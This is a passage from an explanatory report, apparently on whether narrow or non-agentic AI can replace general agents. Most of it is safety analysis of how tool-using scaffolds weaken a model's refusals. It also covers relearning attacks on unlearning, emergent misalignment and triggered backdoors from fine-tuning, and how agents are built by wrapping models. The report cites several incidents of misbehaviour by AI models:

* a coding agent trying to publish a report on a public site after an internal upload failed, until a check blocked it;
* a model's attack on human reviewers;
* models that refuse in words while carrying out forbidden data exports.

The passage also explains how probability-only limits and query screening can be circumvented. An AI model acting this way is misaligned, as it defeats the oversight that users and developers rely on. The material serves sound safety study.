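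Whether this counts as substitution depends on who can restore the missing part, as with a chat model without its tools. A company that keeps the virology module on its own servers still has the more hazardous system, and only access rules restrict its use.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. It is much cheaper than training a new model, so it appeals to companies that already have a general one. But it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped producing it.

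Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a test that separates the two. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and then asked about the remaining 20%. The retraining had not supplied those answers, so a large improvement meant that the model had still contained them. The table gives results for questions about hazardous cybersecurity, where guessing would score about 25%:

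| Method | General knowledge score | Hazardous questions after unlearning | Hazardous questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU, a widely used method | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking, a newer method | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with two added techniques | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU and plain MLP Breaking seem successful, but retraining the model restores nearly everything it had unlearned. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) likewise reports that retraining recovered more than 88% of the original accuracy. An attacker may not need material on the hazardous topic. In an experiment described in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities.

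Xiao and colleagues say the weakness comes from which patterns unlearning changes. Most methods alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which many topics share, so retraining on one topic restores them for the others as well. Their technique directs the changes to weaker patterns, where retraining has more trouble reversing them. The result in the last row of the table is a real advance, but it comes from a fixed attack on a model of modest size, and earlier methods also looked good until someone tried a better attack.

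Filtering is still clearly harder to undo than ordinary unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method. Ordinary unlearning therefore adds a safeguard to a general model rather than replacing it with a narrow one, and if the safeguard fails, the general model remains.

### Why a narrow model might be safer

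The main argument for narrow models is that they may lack the knowledge needed to escape human control. Mythos 5's attack in July 2026 drew on knowledge of programming, code review and people. A model trained only on protein shapes has no representation of a reviewer to deceive. Michaud and colleagues argue more generally that acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so relying on many narrow tools may reduce the risk of losing control.

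This is convincing for a truly narrow model, but it depends on which knowledge the model lacks. A model that only finds and exploits software flaws would be narrow, but it would be good at breaking out of a computer system. The payroll company's model is an intermediate case. If it must read English and understand how offices work, it already has some of the knowledge it would need to mislead its users.

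Narrow systems are also easier to specify and test. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000), and the tests must resemble real use. This is feasible for a model that reads postcodes. But a general model might have 1,000 quite different uses, and testing each to the same standard would take 30 million tests. Even then, people would soon find uses that had not been tested. As Ziosi and colleagues note, what such a system can do depends on its prompts and on the tools that people connect to it.

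Roel Dobbe, a system-safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, uses this to argue against general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) starts from the claim that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and procedures, and never to a model alone. Safety is therefore different from reliability. Highly accurate face recognition can do grave harm if its owner uses it to persecute people, and aviation can tolerate wrong weather forecasts because pilots get updates and know how to respond.

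To make a system safe, engineers have to work out what each part must and must not do. This is hard with software because no physical material limits its complexity, so companies keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands the result. System-safety engineers call this the curse of flexibility, and Dobbe considers large generative models the prime example. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and concludes that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models whose requirements engineers can state.

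Dobbe draws on decades of experience with software accidents, but he doesn't compare accident rates for general and narrow AI. His weather example also leaves room for some general models. If a system can safely include a forecaster that is often wrong, it might also safely include a general model, provided that the model's output passes through a narrow channel and someone competent can reject it. His argument is strongest where the model acts directly or where nobody has time to check its output. It also implies that narrow models, too, are safe only as part of a well-designed system.

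### Misuse in a dangerous domain

Narrowness offers little protection if the one thing a model does well is dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at a small American company that used a model to look for new medicines. The researchers normally set the model to avoid toxic molecules, but for a conference on chemical weapons they set it to favor them. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for predicted toxicity, including known chemical warfare agents.

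The model had no goal of harming anyone and no means of acting. Its toxicity predictions made it both useful for medicine and dangerous, because they could be used to avoid toxic molecules or to find them. The researchers made none of the molecules, and the predictions may often have been wrong. Producing a chemical weapon also takes materials, equipment and skills that this model could not supply. The narrow model was far from harmless, but it was probably less hazardous overall than a general agent, which could help with more of the steps.

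Biological models raise a similar concern. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for sequences resembling known threats. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants. Screening software missed many of them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function. The test shows a weakness in screening, but it doesn't show how many variants would have worked, because the team made none of them for it.

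The episode illustrates that defenders can sometimes tell where to look when a hazard is narrow. Dangerous protein designs have to pass through a DNA supplier or a laboratory before they can hurt anyone, and better screening covers everyone who orders from a participating supplier. But the remaining 3% matters if an attacker can try many designs, and a supplier that doesn't screen offers no protection.

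Many of the riskier tools are already public. *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, 2025) assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the category needing the most urgent attention. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them. The $80 retraining cost is discouraging for these tools, since a filter applied before release may not keep working afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. They also caution that no benchmark exists for converting a model's skill with viral proteins into an amount of biological risk.

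### Errors at machine speed

A narrow agent can do great damage even when nobody misuses it and it has no unintended goal. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, began using new software to route its customers' orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the setting that should have activated the new function activated an old one that Knight had stopped using years before. The old function kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled.

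Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while handling just 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

This was ordinary software, far simpler than any modern neural network. Its simplicity made thorough testing possible but did not guarantee that engineers would do it. The accident also fits Dobbe's view of safety, because the loss came from a combination of old code, a reused setting, a missed server and unread emails.

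Knight lacked an automatic limit on its total exposure. At the average rate of loss, a limit that stopped trading after one minute would have saved about $450 million. A person approving each order would also have noticed the problem almost at once, but that was impractical for a firm handling thousands of orders a minute. An exposure limit is fairly easy to design for a narrow agent because its designers know in advance what can go wrong and can measure it in dollars. A general agent that trades shares one hour and negotiates contracts the next would need many different limits, including some that nobody has thought of.

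### A narrow job does not make a narrow model

The payroll company's cheapest option is to take a general model and train it a little further on Python, which is called fine-tuning. The company might then call the product a Python model, but fine-tuning usually adds a little new behaviour and leaves the model's existing abilities in place. A user who asks the Python model about chemistry may still get a good answer, and if the model refuses, retraining can often undo the refusal.

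Fine-tuning a model for a narrow job can change its behaviour far outside that job. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

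*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in control experiments where the training examples contained secure code, or where the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a company that tested it without the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

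Later researchers produced the effect by training on other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sports. Of each model's 1,344 answers to questions outside its training subject, 26.8% were misaligned after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training. These models learned from deliberately bad examples, so the rates are weak evidence of what happens when a company fine-tunes on good code. They are more relevant to a company whose training data contains bad examples that nobody noticed.

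Researchers disagree about how general emergent misalignment is. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, concentrated in the largest. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes it as broad but uneven, varying widely between questions.

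Some of the earlier findings may also reflect quirks of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misalignment that a handful of good examples at first seemed to cure, but this effect depended largely on differences in answer length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The quick cure therefore offers little reassurance to a company that fine-tunes its model every month.

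Researchers still disagree about the cause, too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations are hard to compare because they rest on different models and data. The kind of misbehaviour varies with the training. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tended to give harmful recommendations.

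The disagreement over how often this happens matters little for substitution. A protein-folding network could not recommend enslaving people or give any of the other answers, however badly someone trained it, because it does not produce language. The fine-tuned models were able to give these answers because they were still general. A buyer who is offered a "narrow" model should therefore ask what it was trained on before it was trained for its task.

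### Comparing the three kinds of system

Narrowness does little to prevent the remaining kind of harm, the loss of human judgement. The AI system that may have weakened doctors' skills in the Polish colonoscopy study was both narrow and passive. People may even trust a narrow adviser more than a general one, because it is right more often about its one task.

The table compares a general agent with two narrow systems that are assumed never to have had broad knowledge. One responds only when someone consults it, and the other acts by itself. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

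| Kind of harm | General agent | Narrow passive model | Narrow agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended goal pursuit | High. It can plan across domains and act on its plans. | Very low. It has few ways to act and knows little about the people overseeing it. | Usually low. It can pursue a badly chosen goal, but mostly within its own domain. |
| Misuse | High. It can help with many kinds of harm and with many steps of each. | Depends on the domain: negligible for chess, serious for toxicology. | Depends on the domain, but the user needs less skill because the system does the work. |
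| Simple error | High. Mistakes can occur anywhere, and nobody can test every use. | Moderate. A person can catch a mistake before acting on it. | High where it acts fast, as at Knight Capital, but easier to test for and to limit. |
| Loss of human judgement | High. People may approve long chains of actions that they haven't followed. | Moderate. People may stop checking its advice or lose the skill to do so. | High. Staff may have forgotten how to take over by the time it fails. |

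## How non-agentic systems are turned into agents

Ordinary software can give goals and a means of acting to a model that has neither, without changing the model. This is called wrapping, and w in the first section's calculation is the share of substitutes that somebody wraps. The programming can take as little as an afternoon, so w depends mostly on how well wrapped models work and on what developers do to prevent wrapping.

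### The wrapping loop

Suppose a landlord has a model that only answers questions, and wants to let a vacant flat by Friday. A short program can turn the model into a letting agent:

1. The program writes down the goal and the actions it is able to carry out, such as posting an advert or sending an email.
2. It asks the model what a competent letting agent would do next.
3. It carries out the answer, for instance by posting an advert.
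4. It adds the result to the text. Perhaps the website rejected the advert because it had no photograph.
5. It returns to step 2 with the longer text, and repeats the cycle until the model answers that the job is done.

The model still only answers questions. The landlord supplies the goal, the program supplies the affordances, and the growing text serves as memory. Bengio and colleagues consider memory essential because a system needs some lasting state to keep track of what it is pursuing. Of their three pillars of agency, the model contributes only intelligence, and a few dozen lines of code add the other two, goals and affordances.

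In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software execute the answers. They add that someone might do this inadvertently, and that feeding the system new observations could give it situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.

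A predictor that returns only probabilities also needs something to propose actions. The program could list ten candidate actions and query the predictor about each. If it queries how likely a competent letting agent would be to take each action, the loop imitates a person. If it instead queries how likely the flat is to be let by Friday after each action, the loop becomes a planner that picks the action most likely to succeed.

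### Why wrapping needs a strong model

Long jobs are chains of steps, and a model that makes too many mistakes rarely reaches the end. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, steps fail independently, and a single failure ruins the job. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
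| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 95% of the time seems excellent in conversation, where a person can ignore an occasional bad answer, but it would finish only about one in 170 jobs that require 100 correct steps in a row. Small gains in accuracy greatly increase the share of long jobs a model can finish. A developer who wraps a model in agent software, sees it fail and concludes that it is safely non-agentic could therefore be wrong about the next version, even if that version is only slightly more accurate.

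Real errors are correlated, which can raise or lower the success rate. Suppose each step fails 10% of the time in one job out of ten and never fails in the other nine. The average step is still 99% reliable, but 90% of 100-step jobs succeed, instead of the 37% that would succeed if errors were independent. But a mistake that enters the log can cause more mistakes, because the model may treat it as fact at every later step.

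The assumption that a single failure ruins the job is even less realistic. If a model that is 99% reliable at each step notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes 90% of 100-step jobs. Fixing errors at this rate helps as much as making a tenth as many, though it doesn't help with errors that can't be undone.

Agents reached roughly this range of reliability some time ago. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If such a task consists of 100 three-minute steps, a 50% success rate implies an effective reliability of 99.3% per step, not counting errors the agent recovers from as failures.

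Recovering from failures is also risky, since an agent that works around obstacles may work around ones that people put there deliberately. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example from inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, whereas a weaker model might simply have reported the failure. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

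### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released as open-source software in March 2023, put this kind of loop around GPT-4. It attracted wide interest but seldom finished anything difficult. It repeated searches it had already made, lost track of earlier results once the log became too long for GPT-4 to read at once, and often kept repeating the same steps until its user gave up. Within weeks, someone had set up a version called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, and was harmless only because the loop didn't work very well.

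The basic loop has changed little since then, but the parts around it have improved. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced an interface that let developers describe tools to a model in a fixed format and receive requests to use them in the same format. Before that, a scaffold had to infer the requested action from ordinary prose. Developers then trained models to use such interfaces. In late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, which spared programmers from writing a separate connection for each pairing.

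Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed in 2025. Programming suits the loop unusually well because failed tests show what went wrong and version control lets people reverse most mistakes. This probably helps explain why software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agents' tool use on Anthropic's public interface in early 2026, as The Decoder reports, while no other field exceeded a few percent. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

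OpenClaw brought wrapping to a much wider public in early 2026. It is a free program that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps, and it works with models from many companies. Its structure is similar to AutoGPT's. The main difference is that the models had become good enough by then. OpenClaw and its offshoots became some of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever.

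*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. Most relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many companies were selling agents built on another company's model. Twenty of the 30 supported the Model Context Protocol. ChatGPT and Perplexity, both launched in 2022 to answer questions, had become agents through later updates, so someone who chose ChatGPT at launch because it could only talk would have had an agent by 2025 without switching products. Staufer and colleagues note that the same chat window can now be used for anything from answering simple questions to acting autonomously on websites, so users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences.

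The index shows that turning models into agents is an ordinary business, and that the developers of the leading models do it themselves. It includes only agents, so it can't show what share of models people turn into agents.

### General agents that call narrow models

A narrow model can become part of an agent without getting any broader. Suppose a general agent is looking for a protein that binds to a certain molecule. It reads papers, writes a candidate sequence, sends it to a structure predictor, studies the result and tries another sequence. Although the predictor still only predicts shapes, the combined system can choose a target, run the predictor thousands of times and email a laboratory to order the best candidate.

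Chemists and biologists already use systems of this kind. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) examines five of them, including ChemToolAgent and Biomni. Each places a general language model inside software that can connect it to scientific databases, specialised programs and computational tools. The model's weights stay the same, but the software changes the information it has at each step and what it can do.

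General agents that can use narrow models as tools weaken the safety case for those models in two ways. First, a narrow model is less hazardous partly because using it takes expertise, which a general agent could supply. In the drug-discovery exercise, for example, somebody had to understand the toxicity model before they could use it to look for poisons. Second, combining models can undo a deliberate gap in knowledge. Filtering virology out of a general model's training data makes it safer, and a virology model is safer because it is limited to one subject. An agent that uses both models has general abilities as well as knowledge of virology.

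Narrowness therefore protects against agents made from the narrow model itself, but much less against agents that call the model as a tool. A developer can control that second use only by controlling which people and programs can call the model.

### How much freedom people give their agents

In its manual mode, Claude Code works as a kind of tool AI, proposing commands that a person approves or rejects. Users can also let it run commands without asking, which makes it a general agent. Their choices are therefore some of the best evidence on whether people will keep using such a system only as an adviser.

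According to The Decoder, a large study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

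Agents had less human oversight on complex tasks. On Anthropic's public interface, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

Even users who keep the approval step rarely reject a request. By Anthropic's figures from mid-2026, they approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the name of the setting that does this as "dangerously skip permissions" and attributes this behavior to approval fatigue. Most of the approved commands were no doubt harmless, so the 97% figure alone doesn't show that people were careless.

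In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made that classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on most of its plans.

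In this test, a guarded agent was safer than an adviser whose user had stopped reading. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the gap is very large. The result is consistent with NIOSH's reasoning that measures requiring steady human effort are unreliable, and tool AI requires that effort.

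People seem to read plans before approving them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that tool AI is more likely to remain a tool if it asks users to make a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

Many other products give people few chances to intervene. Staufer and colleagues found that five of the 30 agents they examined offered no easy way to steer them once they had started. Six business platforms let an event such as an incoming email start an agent with no person involved. Four agents had no documented way to stop them.

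### What wrapping does to a model's safeguards

A chatbot's harmful answer causes harm only if someone acts on it, while an agent can do the harm itself. Turning a model into an agent would therefore add risk even if the model's behavior didn't change, and often its behavior also gets worse.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested AI agents on 110 plainly malicious tasks with simulated tools. One task was to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. Many models complied without any attempt to bypass their safety training. GPT-4o mini refused 22% of requests and Mistral Large 2 refused about 1%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%. The researchers suggested that safety training on conversations might not fully carry over to agents.

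Later researchers tested this by giving the same model similar requests with and without tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or forbidden, so a chatbot that says only that it has no email program has not refused.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that a small Llama model refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% as an agent. To find out why, they examined an internal signal associated with refusal. In the chatbot, a randomly chosen harmful request produced a stronger signal than a randomly chosen harmless one 92.7% of the time. This fell to 74.0% when the model was given descriptions of the available tools in the usual computer-readable format. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised it to 88.5%, while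 keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense did not help much, so the format itself caused most of the drop. They suspect that training on tool use teaches models to treat the format as a cue to act.

Lee and colleagues ran their comparison with 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful. They tried each one three times and counted it as answered if any reply was harmful. They also tried an adaptive attack, which rewords a request in the light of the model's earlier replies. The table shows how widely the effect varies:

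| Study | Model and set-up | What it counts | Model alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Harmful requests refused | 58% | 3% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent | Harmful requests answered | 2% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.2 in STELLA | Harmful requests answered | 2% | 2% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in five scientific agents, adaptive attack | Harmful requests answered | 2% | 38–60% |
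| Lee and colleagues | GPT-6-Luna in five scientific agents, adaptive attack | Harmful requests answered | 2% | 8–30% |

Without an attack, GPT-6-Luna was no more compliant in any of the five agents than on its own, so the gap may be smaller in newer models. Language models judged the replies, and no chemist checked whether the answers would have worked. Lee and colleagues also could not tell which part of the surrounding software caused the increases.

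Models sometimes refuse a harmful request in words but act on it when given tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models tools and requests that matched harmful ones they had refused in conversation. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of these requests led to an unsafe action. The model with the lowest rate seldom used tools at all, and when it did so for a harmful request, the action was always unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found models that refused a request while carrying it out. One replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it was requesting and exporting the forbidden clinical data. The paper recorded 219 cases of this general kind in several thousand runs across six leading models, even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised.

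Whoever builds the agent can restore much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful tasks. In tests described in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful tasks as plain agents. They refused over 90% once the scaffold included a step for reasoning about safety and offered refusal as a possible action, and they still completed nearly all harmless tasks. Pan and colleagues raised the average refusal rate of four models from 23.8% to 70.6% by having each model judge the request against plain-text descriptions of the tools before acting.

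These repairs are part of the scaffold, though, so they protect people only if the builder installs them. Few builders seem to check whether their agents need them. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four. Developers may have tested others without publishing the results.

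### What could keep a substitute from being wrapped

Developers may be able to prevent a model from being turned into an agent in several ways, most of which depend on keeping the model on their own computers.

A developer that hosts its model can see every question users send. Wrapping is fairly easy to recognise, because the wrapper repeatedly sends the same log, slightly longer each time, with a request for the next action. The developer can then close the account. Hosting has not prevented wrapping so far, mainly because the companies that host the leading models earn money from agents. A developer such as LawZero could choose to block it.

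A host can also screen individual questions with a guardrail like Scientist AI's. This would stop a request for an obviously dangerous step, but it would be less effective against an agent whose individual steps look innocent, such as emailing a supplier or renting a server. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures can't solve the problem alone, and that laws and treaties are needed too.

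Restricting a predictor's output to probabilities mostly just makes wrapping it into an agent slower. A program can extract a sentence by querying the predictor for the probability that the next word is in the first half of the dictionary, choosing a half accordingly, and repeating the process on that half until one word remains. With 50,000 words, this takes 16 queries per word. A 20-word command therefore takes 320 queries, and a job with 50 such commands takes 16,000.

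That slowness matters when queries are limited. At 200 questions a day, the 50-command job would take 80 days, whereas a model that writes text could do it in one morning with 50 questions. But a user could avoid most of this delay by having a small open model suggest five commands at each step for the predictor to rank. The job would then need only 250 questions, or a little over a day. The small model would only need to include a sensible option among its five.

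Query limits also get in the way of legitimate work. A chemist screening 10,000 molecules needs 10,000 answers, so their query volume looks much like an agent's. Raising the limit for approved customers would help, provided the developer checks how they use it.

A model's licence can forbid people to build agents on it. A hospital or a bank would probably comply, because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous hobbyist might never read the terms. A licence is therefore most useful for preventing large organisations from building agents, which matters a lot if they account for most of the model's use.

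Lack of breadth, unlike lack of agency, doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. For example, nobody can build the letting program around a protein network, because the network produces no language.

Once a developer releases the weights, meaning the numbers in the trained network, anyone can download them and run the model privately, without hosted access or query limits. Anyone who writes a new scaffold can also leave out the screening of questions, because it takes place in software around the model. Users with enough computing power can work around the restriction to probabilities, and a skilled user could retrain the network to write text directly. The licence still applies, but the developer can no longer see who breaks it or cut them off.

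Lack of breadth is the only limit that can remain after a model's weights are openly released, and only if the missing knowledge was never in the model or is hard to restore. Even then, a general agent can still call the released model. A developer who wants a broad predictor to stay non-agentic therefore has to keep its weights private and protect them from theft.

### Whether a wrapped predictor is safer than a trained agent

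If people will wrap predictors anyway, it matters how the resulting agents compare with agents trained by reinforcement learning on results. The earlier calculation gave the wrapped substitute a hazard of 8 and the original agent a hazard of 10. Those numbers were invented, and no experiment can measure the real ones yet because there is no finished Scientist AI to wrap. The models in the tests above had all been trained to follow instructions, so those tests provide little evidence about a pure predictor.

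One argument for the wrapped predictor is that its goal is outside the model. In the letting example, the goal is a line of text that anyone can read, change or delete, and the model has no goal without the program. Reinforcement learning can leave goals in the network itself, where nobody can read them reliably and where they persist from one task to the next. It can also reward a model for cheating that goes unnoticed.

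When a program repeatedly uses a predictor to choose actions, the same predictor could also check each action for harm before the program carries it out. If the predictor has no goals of its own, this check is more trustworthy than a trained agent's check on itself, because an agent with goals might have a reason to give a false answer.

Critics can argue that the danger comes from pursuing goals competently, whether the goal is in the model or in the program that uses it. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Suppose a landlord's program uses a predictor to choose the advert most likely to let a flat by Friday. The predictor gives an honest advert a 60% chance and one that conceals the damp an 80% chance. The program picks the dishonest advert, even though the predictor gave truthful answers and had no goals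 of its own.

The risk of running a predictor in a loop depends on the question it is given at each step. If the question is what a competent letting agent would do, the system will act roughly as a person would, including with human dishonesty, but is unlikely to come up with a scheme that no person would try. Asking what would work best removes that limit, and a better predictor can then find more extreme schemes. This second approach is also likely to get better results, so users who care only about results will tend to prefer it.

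Users may also reintroduce training on results. A landlord who tries several programs and keeps the one that fills flats fastest is weakly selecting for success. If the predictor's weights are public, anyone can turn it into a trained agent by applying reinforcement learning to it directly.

The wrapped predictor still seems less likely than a trained agent to pursue unintended goals, at least if a careful person writes the program and includes the check for harm. But it could well be worse for misuse. A trained agent may refuse a malicious request, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for most of the tasks in AgentHarm. A bare predictor has not been trained to refuse, so it would estimate the best way to order a fake passport just as it would estimate the best way to rent out a flat.

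## What substitution costs in capability and speed

Replacing an agent with a safer system may make the work slower, worse or both. The writer Gwern Branwen predicts both in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents have an economic advantage because waiting for human approval wastes most of the speed AI offers. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better when it can choose what to look at and what to try.

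### Waiting for a person

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. If human review takes a share r of the original time and AI does the rest k times faster, then

Speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/k)

If a human step takes up a fraction r of the original time, AI can speed up the whole task by a factor of at most 1/r. Suppose an insurance clerk spends an hour on each claim, including 30 minutes checking the result. If AI does everything except the checking instantly, a claim still takes 30 minutes, so the work goes twice as fast. If checking takes only six minutes of the hour, the limit is tenfold. In Gwern's example, the human overseer of a share-trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so improving the program could at most double the speed of each decision.

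| Share of time spent on review | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | None |

If human review takes 10% of the total time when a clerk does the rest of the work, the insurer loses about half the possible speed-up from an AI 10 times faster than the clerk, and about nine-tenths from one 100 times faster. Keeping a person in the process therefore sacrifices a larger share of the speed-up as AI gets faster, even if the reviewer doesn't slow down. Gwern expects firms to replace the reviewer eventually, perhaps with an AI that is worse in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

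Amdahl's law applies to a single job, though, and an insurer has many claims, so it can hire 100 reviewers and clear 100 claims at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI agents, notes that agents can get through more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. Review then adds to the insurer's wage bill rather than limiting how many claims it can clear. At $40 an hour, six minutes of checking costs $4, which is reasonable for a claim worth thousands but too much for a question about opening hours. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help a share trader, because the price will have moved before anyone reads the recommendation.

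Slow physical steps limit agents as well, so choosing an adviser instead adds almost no delay when those steps take most of the time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, one for design and nine for laboratory work and trials. An agent that designs the drug in a day cuts the total to about nine years. An adviser whose design needs two weeks of human review cuts it to about nine years and two weeks, which is 0.4% longer.

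Agents working in a team also slow each other down. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adjusts Amdahl's law for the effort that agents spend coordinating in ordinary language, which is less precise than a computer protocol. If 100 agents share a job and can split up 99% of it, Amdahl's law gives a 50-fold speed-up, but this drops to 17-fold if coordination makes each agent only a fifth as effective. The adjustment is rough, but it shows why advisers should be compared with agents as they actually perform.

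Gwern also argues that human involvement eventually makes the results worse. One example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and people now mainly prepare opening moves.

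Chess has a fixed goal and exact rules, so people probably remain useful for longer in other kinds of work. *Human Tool* (2026) describes a user study in which an AI agent ran the work and called on people when it needed their judgement. On a creative task, the average quality score given by a language model rose from 58.6 to 68.4. Interviews suggested that quality improved because the agent took over coordination, such as dividing up the task and tracking progress. A tool AI leaves that coordination to people, so its users may produce somewhat worse work even when they are in no hurry.

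### Whether agency makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's second argument would matter even to a buyer with unlimited time. A system can make useful choices at many levels, such as which part of an image to examine closely, how long to think about a question, which examples to train on, and which experiment to run next.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a glue fails. It needs roughly 1,000 tests to find the answer to within a degree or so if it picks temperatures at random, but only 10 if it starts at 500 and halves the remaining range after each test. Gwern cites theoretical results in which choosing each example based on earlier results similarly reduces the number required from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

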